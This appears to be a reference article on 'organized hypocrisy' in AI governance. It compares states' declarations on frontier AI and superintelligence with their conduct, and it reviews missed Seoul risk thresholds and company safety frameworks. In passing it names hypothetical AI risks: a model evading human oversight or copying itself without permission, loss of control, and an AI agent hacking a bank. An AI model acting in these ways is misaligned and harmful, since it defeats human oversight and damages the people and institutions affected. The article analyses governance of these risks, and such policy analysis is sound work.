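# Organized hypocrisy in AI governance: states that endorse restraint while pursuing advanced AI

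## What organized hypocrisy is

Organized hypocrisy is a lasting pattern in which an organization or a state professes a norm and regularly acts against it without giving it up. The idea comes from research on Swedish local government, and political scientists later used it to explain how states treat sovereignty. In AI policy, it could apply when a government signs a call for human control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), such as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and in the same year backs a large expansion of the data centers that developers need to train such models. Both acts are public, and the government disowns neither. Whether they contradict each other depends on what the government promised and what the data centers are for.

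A norm is a shared standard of how actors of a given kind ought to behave. Under a restraint norm, states ought to limit, delay or forgo developing or using some kind of AI. A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable, rather than as an option to be weighed against others. For example, a family short of money may consider selling its car but would never consider selling a child. An endorsement is a government's public statement that it accepts a norm, whether or not the statement is legally binding. Even a long list of endorsements would not prove that a taboo exists, because a taboo is a matter of how officials think.

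### Brunsson: talk, decisions and action

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organization theorist, named the idea in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), a book on how conflict between ideology and action can help an organization survive. His argument, which he had already laid out in the article *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), starts from organizations' need for outside support. To get it, they usually have to show that they share the values of the people who give it. A company can look for a market where those values agree, but a government cannot pick its constituents, who want incompatible things.

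Taking action and representing conflicting interests require opposite arrangements. People who want to get something built have to settle on one plan, play down its drawbacks and stop arguing, whereas a council needs open disagreement, many alternatives and long debates to show each group that someone speaks for it. Brunsson argues that an organization has three kinds of output, talk, decisions and products (called actions in his later work), and can satisfy a different group with each. Contradictory products are expensive, but contradictory speeches and resolutions take few resources as long as nobody has to carry them out.

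His best example is a town he calls Runtown, where the voters wanted several large investments but the town could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school first, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians wrote a new list that ranked the school next to last, above a project the town had already formally decided on. The budget a month later left out both and included four others, two from the top of the list and two from the bottom. Over the following year the town carried out only one project, a new town hall, though it had supported many others on paper.

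None of this requires anyone to lie. Brunsson stresses that inconsistency arises easily wherever departments or parties act with some independence, even if every individual is consistent. (Some individuals in Runtown were not. They voted for certain decisions in the town's executive and against the same decisions in the full council, because they thought the council was there to put disagreement on display.)

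Decoupling is the separation, inside one organization or state, of what people say from what they decide and do. Brunsson found four forms of it in local government:

- Over time: Runtown went through quarrelsome periods, in which it carried out almost nothing, and united periods in which it acted.
- Over issues: councils can fight in public about tax rates, where a majority vote settles the matter, and look for quiet agreement on city planning.
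- Over audiences: Swedish councils negotiated with companies in closed committees and showed their divisions to voters before elections.
- Over subunits: elected politicians debate and decide while the administration acts.

Separation by subunit carries over most easily to a national government, where a foreign ministry may sign declarations while an industry or defense ministry pays for computing. Brunsson also notes that politicians can decide first and expect the administration to follow, or the administration can act first and ask the politicians to approve. Deciding first leaves more room for debate and leads to action less often, and Brunsson expects organizations to prefer it in certain cases, including when they do not want the action at all. A declaration about how a government will treat some future technology is an example of deciding first.

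In later work Brunsson went beyond the claim that talk and action are disconnected. He argued that talk in one direction makes action in that direction less likely, because it satisfies people who would otherwise press for the action. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, cite his example of a council for gender equality. Once the council exists, everyone feels reassured that somebody is dealing with the issue, and action can wait. In his 1986 article, Brunsson notes that the most extensive socialization of Swedish industry came under a liberal government, after 44 years of socialist rule, and tentatively suggests that an ideology opposed to an action makes the action easier to take.

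The political scientist Michael Lipson calls this reverse connection counter-coupling and finds it at the United Nations in a conference paper, *Dilemmas of Global Governance* (2006). During the Bosnian war, the Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other cities "safe areas" while the French and British governments faced pressure at home to intervene. The UN force commander had estimated that deterring attacks on these areas would take 34,000 troops, but the Council authorized 7,600. As evidence that this was not a miscalculation, Lipson cites the commander's estimate and notes that Bosnian Serb forces had already defied UN troops escorting relief convoys. This is good evidence that members of the Council knew the resolutions were hollow, but weaker evidence that the resolutions caused the inaction, since nobody knows whether France and Britain would have sent more troops without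 them.

Christensen and colleagues object that Brunsson has replaced one simple causal story with another and focuses too much on the short run. They argue that talk may pacify critics now and still lead to action later, because people often work out what a commitment involves only after they have made it. Their argument concerns corporate responsibility and is mostly conceptual, so it establishes that talk can turn into action but not how often it does. Still, Brunsson's theory cannot rule out that possibility for any particular AI declaration, and the dispute over such declarations is about their long-run effects.

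### Krasner: two logics and the case of Greece

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, brought the term into international relations with *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) and restated the argument in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001). He relies on James March and Johan Olsen's distinction between two ways of choosing. Under a logic of consequences, a ruler works out which option best serves a given set of preferences. Under a logic of appropriateness, the ruler asks what someone in that role ought to do, and does it.

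Krasner contends that expected consequences usually shape what states do more than norms. Strong states can override weak ones. Norms also conflict with each other, since a government cannot fully respect nonintervention and also enforce human rights abroad. Rulers owe their position to people at home, whose demands tend to outweigh foreign expectations, and no authority above them decides which norm applies. Yet the norms survive. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, describes them as durable but only weakly institutionalized, meaning that everyone knows them but can easily depart from them.

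Nineteenth-century Greece illustrates organized hypocrisy about the norm that no outside authority governs inside a state's borders. When Greece became a recognized independent state in 1832, it received a loan of 60 million francs from Britain, France and Russia, on condition that treasury receipts went first to interest and repayment. In 1838 a French administrator took over all its finances. Greece defaulted and could not raise new loans in the middle of the century. After 1878 it borrowed again by pledging particular revenues, including the customs at Athens and Piraeus and the state monopolies on salt, petroleum, matches and playing cards.

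In 1897 Greece lost a war with Turkey over Crete and could pay neither its creditors nor the indemnity. Germany and France pressed for an international commission of control. Greece gave in when it became clear that it could get new funds no other way, and Britain, until then more sympathetic to Greek autonomy, accepted the arrangement. Each major power appointed one member. The commission chose which revenues were needed for the debt and the indemnity, and had absolute control over them. One member of the Greek parliament argued that the commission suspended the country's independence.

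Under the logic of appropriateness, the powers should not have asked for the commission and Greece should have refused it. The arrangement made sense under the logic of consequences because the creditors got security and the Greek government got money. Other states still regarded Greece as sovereign, and the norm of autonomy outlived the commission. Krasner observes that outside control over weak borrowers has coexisted for two centuries with the principle that forbids it.

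Krasner classes such loans as contracts, which each side keeps only while the other does. He classes human rights accords as conventions, under which one government's compliance does not depend on another's. His figures for conventions show why counting signatures can mislead. By September 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments then in existence, and the United States had ratified six. Krasner writes that signing may change nothing for a repressive state if monitoring is weak and few people at home care. In AI, a government that would hold back only if its rivals did is offering a contract, even if it signs a text that reads like a convention.

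Krasner later argued in *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2010) that the pattern has lasted because the actors who matter have had no incentive to bring principle and behavior closer together. That could change if the most powerful states faced a threat to their core security that the existing rules could not accommodate. Even then, the gap might widen or the rules might change.

If Krasner is right, a taboo among states should be rare, because a taboo is the logic of appropriateness with no calculation left. But he may underrate norms. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, complains that Krasner's book catalogs violations of sovereignty without offering a way to compare them with the occasions when states respected it. Krasner partly concedes this. In the 2001 article he calls the inferences from his loan and minority-rights cases modest, because he had picked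 cases in which violations occurred. He then turns to the major peace treaties since 1648, which he did not pick that way, and reports violations in all of them. Philpott's deeper objection is that compliance is the wrong measure, or at least not the only one, because norms of sovereignty also determine which bodies count as states. Philpott's first complaint applies directly to AI, since a list of signatories that are building data centers shows that contradictions may exist but not how those governments would have behaved had they signed nothing.

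### Where the two accounts differ

Brunsson and Krasner cite each other, but Lipson notes that neither has spelled out how their versions differ. For Brunsson, the hypocrite is an organization whose parts answer to different people, and the contradiction often arises without anyone planning it. For Krasner, the hypocrite is a calculating ruler who endorses the norm but acts on interest. Lipson's earlier *Peacekeeping* (2002) adds that the two logics coexist in Brunsson's organizations and neither prevails, whereas Krasner expects the logic of consequences to prevail.

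The difference between Krasner's and Brunsson's accounts affects what an investigator should look for. If a government fits Krasner's account, some person or small group knew that it had endorsed restraint while building advanced AI, and weighed one against the other. If it fits Brunsson's, there may be no such person, and failing to find a memo that shows deliberate hypocrisy would not mean that the government is consistent. Outside pressure would also work differently. A calculating leader may change course when inconsistency becomes more damaging, while a divided government may respond by having one ministry issue another declaration as AI development continues elsewhere.

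Lipson thinks Krasner's version suits national security policy, where a state often acts almost like a single decision-maker, and Brunsson's suits bodies like the UN. He adds that bureaucratic politics can make even security policy less unified. AI policy mixes security with industry and science, so either version could fit a given state.

### Near neighbors, and a working test

Lying is one of several things that can be mistaken for organized hypocrisy. A liar asserts what he believes to be false in order to deceive. Organized hypocrisy can include many lies, but it doesn't require an intent to deceive. Sincerity is also hard to judge from outside. Lipson discusses a distinction by the political theorist Suzanne Dovi between "vicious hypocrites", who never meant to keep to their stated principles, and "tragic compromisers", who have to break one principle they really hold because it conflicts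 with another. Dovi's main example of vicious hypocrisy is American conduct in the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, which Lipson considers a clear case of tragic compromise. Since scholars can disagree this much about such a widely observed war, a test for organized hypocrisy in AI policy should not depend on judging officials' sincerity.

A government that breaks its word once and then returns to compliance has committed an ordinary norm violation, not organized hypocrisy. A government that openly withdraws its endorsement of restraint and then builds advanced AI may be reckless, but it isn't engaging in organized hypocrisy either, because its words and actions agree.

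Incapacity is harder to distinguish from hypocrisy. Some states adopt the formal structures of modern government but lack the resources to make them work, and it would be unfair to call that hypocrisy. The same applies to a government that promises to supervise frontier models but has no staff able to do it, at least until it has had the time and money to hire some.

The last related concept is a promise too vague to break, such as a pledge to develop AI "responsibly", which hardly any conduct would contradict. This is not organized hypocrisy, because the pledge sets no definite norm for a government to violate. It can still serve as cover, shielding the government's conduct from pressure whether or not anyone intended it to.

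Brunsson and Krasner wrote to explain a pattern and left no checklist for spotting it. The four-part working test below is this reference's own.

1. The government professed a norm, in public and in terms definite enough to break.
2. Its conduct contradicts that norm as stated.
3. Compliance was possible.
4. The pattern lasts: the government keeps professing the norm and keeps acting against it.

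The test leaves out motive. It also leaves out cause, because the cause is usually what people are arguing about. Lipson's definition does include cause, since it requires the inconsistency to be a response to conflicting outside pressures.

Two of the parts need care in AI cases. Officials may say that they could not hold back while rivals pressed ahead. That may be a good reason, but holding back was still possible despite the disadvantage, so the third part is met. If the government had said from the start that it would hold back only if its rivals verifiably did too, then building while they build does not contradict the promise, and the case fails on the second part. The judgment therefore depends on whether the original endorsement included that condition or the government added it later. The fourth part has no sharp threshold. A declaration followed by a subsidy a few months later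 is a contrast, but it takes some years of both to make a pattern.

### What a superintelligence taboo would forbid

The most far-reaching restraint norm under discussion concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include AI scientists and well-known public figures, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

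This is a call for a ban that could be lifted later, so it is not strictly a taboo, and the people who signed it did so as individuals rather than on behalf of any state. But it does show what a taboo would have to cover. The ban would apply to development, so a state could not build such a system and promise never to use it. It would not cover medical software, chatbots and any other AI below the threshold, or the data centers that run them.

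That makes the second part of the test hard to apply. A government that endorsed the taboo would break it by funding a project whose declared aim was superintelligence, and arguably by giving such a project land and power while knowing that aim. Paying for a national computing cluster would not break it on its own. Much public support for AI probably falls between these cases, because the same chips can train a model for hospitals or a larger frontier model. There is also no agreed point at which a frontier program becomes a superintelligence program. Under a broader norm, such as one that states should slow frontier AI in general, paying for the same cluster could plainly contradict what the government endorsed. People who call a government hypocritical for building data centers often have this broader norm in mind, but the government may have endorsed only the narrower one.

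The word "superintelligence" has also become ambiguous. Since September 2026, US officials have used "super intelligence", often as two words, to mean AI in general. An agreement or office with that phrase in its name may have nothing to do with machines that outperform humans at nearly everything. A government that signs a document on "super intelligence" has not necessarily endorsed a taboo on superintelligence or accepted any limit on developing it.

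## What states have promised about advanced AI

Governments issued six main joint declarations on advanced AI between November 2023 and November 2026. None is legally binding, and none rules out developing superintelligence or any other kind of AI. Some do contain promises that a government could break, though, so the wording matters. The promises fall into four kinds, according to what they would forbid:

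- Nothing. Governments state a shared concern or hope, and hardly any conduct would contradict it.
- Skipping a procedure, such as testing a model before release or reporting a serious incident.
- A use, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.
- Development itself. Nobody may build the system, whatever they mean to do with it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to identify the risks together and base national policies on them. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but did not require any particular test. The only date they set was for meeting again in 2024. This is a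 promise of the first kind, and its signatories are more remarkable than its text because they include both the United States and China. The two did not both sign another of the six declarations until 2026.

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further, agreeing to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. The ministers' examples included a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight or copy itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France, which is the closest any of the six declarations comes to setting a deadline for governments. Agreed thresholds would help governments recognize a dangerous model,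 but the ministers did not promise to stop anyone from building one.

At the same summit, sixteen companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds. The governments attending made no matching promise about what they would fund or permit.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. Its statement, which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six priorities. The second includes "safe" among seven adjectives for the AI that signatories want. The concrete actions include a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory for AI's energy use. A note in the AI Action Summit's copy of the statement limits it to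 civil applications, so a signatory can develop AI for its army without contradicting it.

The Brussels Times, in *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025), counted China, France and India among the declaration's signatories and noted that Britain, like the United States, had not signed. The two governments refused for nearly opposite reasons. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, quotes US vice president JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and a British spokesperson's complaint that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence of where a government stands on restraint, because a government may refuse a text for asking either too much or too little.

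India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The United States was first reported to be staying out of the New Delhi declaration, but it is on the final list of 88 countries and international organizations, as are China and Britain. The signatories call for secure and trustworthy AI and point to voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of testing tools, but they set no deadline or limit. The declaration has the most signatories of the six, probably because it commits them to so little.

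### The two calls of 2026

On September 21, 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, organized by President Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Its 22 first signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. India, Japan and South Korea were also absent, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*.

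The leaders "call for" action by three groups. They want companies to develop safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations. They want UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders set no deadlines and did not define the thresholds.

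Nearly all of the Call is about procedure. The testing comes before deployment, so a government can fund the training of a model of any size and still be consistent with the Call. If a model crossed a threshold, the consequence would be a meeting of states. In one sentence the leaders go further and declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control." A government that backed an uncontrollable system would contradict this sentence even if the system were never released. On that reading, the Call already rules out an uncontrollable superintelligence. But the leaders named no way to tell whether a system is under control, so a government accused of breaking the promise could claim that its system was.

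In the text, the presidents and prime ministers cite warnings from scientists and executives that AI could develop faster than people can manage the risks. But the organizers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, InfoCom reported in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development, as The Straits Times recalled in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. At least in public, several of the people building frontier AI were therefore asking for more restraint than the presidents and prime ministers were.

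Stubb's comments suggest one reason. He wanted to build momentum until the United States and China joined, and he thought some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. He personally favors a new UN body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but he left the form open so that distrust of the UN would not stop the initiative. The strategy has brought in more states, but not the United States or China. Shortly before November 23, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 32 states and the European Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

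Gill also cited figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, compared with six in low-income countries. If a poor signatory reports no incidents, the reason may be a lack of capacity rather than hypocrisy.

On November 9, 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the next declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories: six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four research and civil-society groups. All six states except France had signed the September call at its launch. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did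 not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Britain and Japan also took part but were not among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026).

The signatories begin by reaffirming their shared interest in *building* advanced AI, so nobody could mistake the Paris Call for a promise to hold back. Its verbs are stronger than those of September, however, because the signatories "commit" and "agree" to things themselves:

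- Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control.
- They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository.
- They will ensure strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, with independent evaluation.

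ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes further commitments. Signatories are to strengthen early warnings and reporting of serious incidents. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and set up ways to shut the models down. Policymakers are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

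Some of these promises are specific enough to break. A signatory government would do so if it evaluated a frontier model and withheld harmless results. What the promise about safety standards requires depends on what each national authority has adopted, so it requires little where an authority has adopted little. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. Stanciuc's report adds that there are no shared risk limits.

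The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification, meaning ways to check that others do what they promised, among its urgent priorities. The Canadian version of the same sentence leaves the word out. This may only be a drafting slip, but a government that would hold back only if its rivals verifiably did the same would care about that word more than most others in the text.

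More states signed within two weeks. Gill counted 17 states and ten developers, and a few days later Macron cited 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a market. If governments adopted that idea, breaking the promises would have consequences.

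The table shows how the United States, China, Britain and France responded to each text at its launch, except for New Delhi, where it uses the final list.

| Declaration | United States | China | Britain | France | Deadline for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | signed | signed | signed | signed | none |
| Seoul ministerial, May 2024 | signed | no | signed | signed | proposals on thresholds before the next summit |
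| Paris summit, February 2025 | no | signed | no | signed | none |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | signed | signed | signed | signed | none |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | no | no | no | no | none |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | no | no | no | signed | none |

The texts from Bletchley, the Paris summit and New Delhi don't forbid anything. China signed all three, and the United States signed all but the Paris text. The two countries have never both signed a text that calls for a procedure. The sample is small, and changes of government explain some of the pattern, but declarations that call for more have been less likely to cover both of the countries that lead in AI.

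### Promises about military use

States have made their promises about military AI separately, because the 2025 Paris summit excluded the subject and most other civil meetings avoided it. The clearest promise concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar joint statement in 2022. Under this promise, a government may not hand a launch decision to a machine, but it can still train more capable models and use AI elsewhere in its armed forces.

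In November 2026, great powers reached a further understanding that dealt with AI in military decisions more broadly, but no written statement included it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions it covers or what would breach it. This makes it too vague to count as a promise under the working test for organized hypocrisy.

Governments also discuss military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action." At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the agreement, and the United States and China declined, as InfoCom reported in *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026). The agreement's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear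 chains of command, risk assessments and training for operators. Each government would share information about its national oversight only where it judged this consistent with national security.

Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the document was not binding. Tension between the United States and its European allies also made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be more limited than their adversaries.

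Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons are further from a result. Governments extended them to 2028 just before a UN summit on AI safety in November 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

### No declaration forbids development

States have not endorsed a prohibition on developing superintelligence, even as an aspiration, in these declarations or any other joint text. An individual minister or parliament may have gone further at home.

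The demand for a ban on developing superintelligence has come from private citizens. Signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence include a former president of Ireland, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and several British and European parliamentarians, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, wrote that the statement was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. A later civil-society declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the demand almost word for word and includes others about off-switches and independent oversight.

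No government has endorsed a superintelligence taboo in these texts, so a signatory that builds frontier AI isn't being hypocritical about one. A critic can use the declarations to show, at most, that a government broke a promise about testing, reporting, human control or military use. Governments' records on these weaker promises are only indirect evidence of whether a superintelligence taboo, if states endorsed one, would constrain them or let them appear restrained while they pursued it. A state might take a publicly signed ban more seriously than a promise about incident reports, or less seriously because the ban would be harder to keep.

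### What the United States and China say

The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, but under Donald Trump it has opposed international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI, and Trump has also rejected international control at the UN. In September 2026 a White House official said that Washington would press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Three weeks later, Stubb and Støre asked UN members to explore creating such a body.

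Trump's administration prefers voluntary commitments by companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (Mediafax) describes it as a voluntary code of conduct. The accord sets procedures for the companies to follow. Despite its name, it does not endorse a taboo on superintelligence, and the US government did not promise in it to limit its own activities.

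A state that openly rejects restraint is not being hypocritical when it pursues advanced AI, and the Trump administration's support for a rapid expansion of AI is consistent with its stated position. The United States could still be hypocritical about narrower promises it has made, such as its promise on nuclear decisions, if the present administration still endorses that promise.

China's position is harder to classify because it has promised to keep AI under human control but has not promised to slow development. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that AI should always remain under human control, and Chinese officials have kept using that language. Mesazhi reported in September 2026 that both Washington and Beijing had rejected calls to slow development for the sake of safety. Fast development is consistent with China's promise as long as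 Chinese officials believe that they can control the systems that Chinese companies build. Building a system that China's own experts said they could not control would contradict that promise.

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The channel is another procedural commitment, which either side would break by concealing an incident it had agreed to report. Neither government agreed to stop or delay any project. Despite its modest terms, the arrangement matters because it includes the two countries missing from both calls of 2026, and they would have to deal with each other to agree on any restraint that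 depends on the other side doing the same.

### The red-lines deadline

In September 2025 more than 300 prominent figures urged governments, in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning limits that no AI developer may cross, with robust enforcement. This request went further than any of the six declarations. According to the campaign's French page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the supporters include 11 former heads of state and ministers. The campaigners left the list of red lines open, so an agreement could have covered uses, development or both.

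As of early December 2026, governments have not reached a global agreement on advanced AI, though not for lack of concern. At that year's UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised worries about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

An agreement still appears far off. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Gill said the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Even if governments meet Guterres's target, they will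 have agreed only on procedures, a year after the campaigners' deadline.

The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, was a statement by the hosts, not a negotiated agreement among states. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a pledge from the United States or China. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted more than the document contains, arguing that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank and that her government should be able to switch off any system it buys.

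The last large meeting of leaders before the deadline is the G20 summit in Miami on December 14–15 (Reuters, *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit*, 2026). The United States, the host, has put AI on the agenda under the heading of innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, and it wants members to create no new oversight bodies. A red-lines agreement in Miami would require the United States to reverse its position within days. Several G20 members, including Germany, Canada and Australia, have signed the call to explore a new oversight body, so they will have to decide whether to argue for it in Miami or accept a text that leaves it out.

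Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a leading priority. The summit will be in Manchester on November 27–28, a few days after Guterres's one-year target date.

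## What the same states have done

The Seoul promise on risk thresholds is the easiest to check because it had a target date. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025, but they had no shared thresholds by then and have not agreed on any since.

### The missing Seoul thresholds

Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, and the UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own sentence, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes in full, is weaker. They "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers, and they have an "ambition" of developing proposals. A government would clearly break this promise only if it never tried, since trying and failing would still count as keeping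 it.

There is little public sign that the states tried to set thresholds. In January 2025, a few weeks before the deadline, the think tank The Future Society and its partners were still asking the summit's participants for concrete ones, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). France, the host, was emphasizing access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. A year later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set. In September 2026, the leaders who signed the Call for Control proposed an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The institution would need such thresholds to do this, and several of the leaders' governments had agreed at Seoul to work on them.

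Part of the reason is technical. Companies often define a dangerous model as one that gives "meaningful uplift" to somebody making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, argues that this phrase identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. Two honest evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it met the definition. Still, the ministers had only hoped for proposals, and rough ones don't require a perfect measure.

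The EU came closest to delivering the shared risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had set out to find. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. A company that follows it has to define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. Two months later, California passed a law that makes large developers publish the thresholds they use. Both the EU and California require thresholds but let each company decide where to set them.

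### Whether companies kept their Seoul commitments

The companies did better than the governments. At the Seoul summit, sixteen of them promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit, and four more signed up later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes in its history of British AI policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with frameworks by March 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so nine had published theirs in the ten months after the Seoul summit.

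METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve companies with a published safety policy in its December 2025 edition, which left eight of the twenty signatories without one. Six of these had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu in China, Inflection in the United States, Mistral in France, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

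IBM may now have published a safety framework that covers severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey from November, cites an IBM document described as a safety and governance framework, though this could be the summary that METR had already discounted. If IBM's document does qualify and nothing else has changed, seven companies still lack such a framework.

The timing suggests the deadline mattered, since nine companies published around it and none did in the nine months after March. Some might have published anyway because EU rules were coming, but those rules alone gave them no particular reason to finish before the Paris summit.

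The companies' hardest promise at Seoul was that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR compared the twelve policies and found that nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. So at the end of 2025, fewer than half of the signatories had a written rule for when they would stop development.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, one of those eight, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic made the change in February 2026, citing collective action problems. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step looks like the one to refuse.

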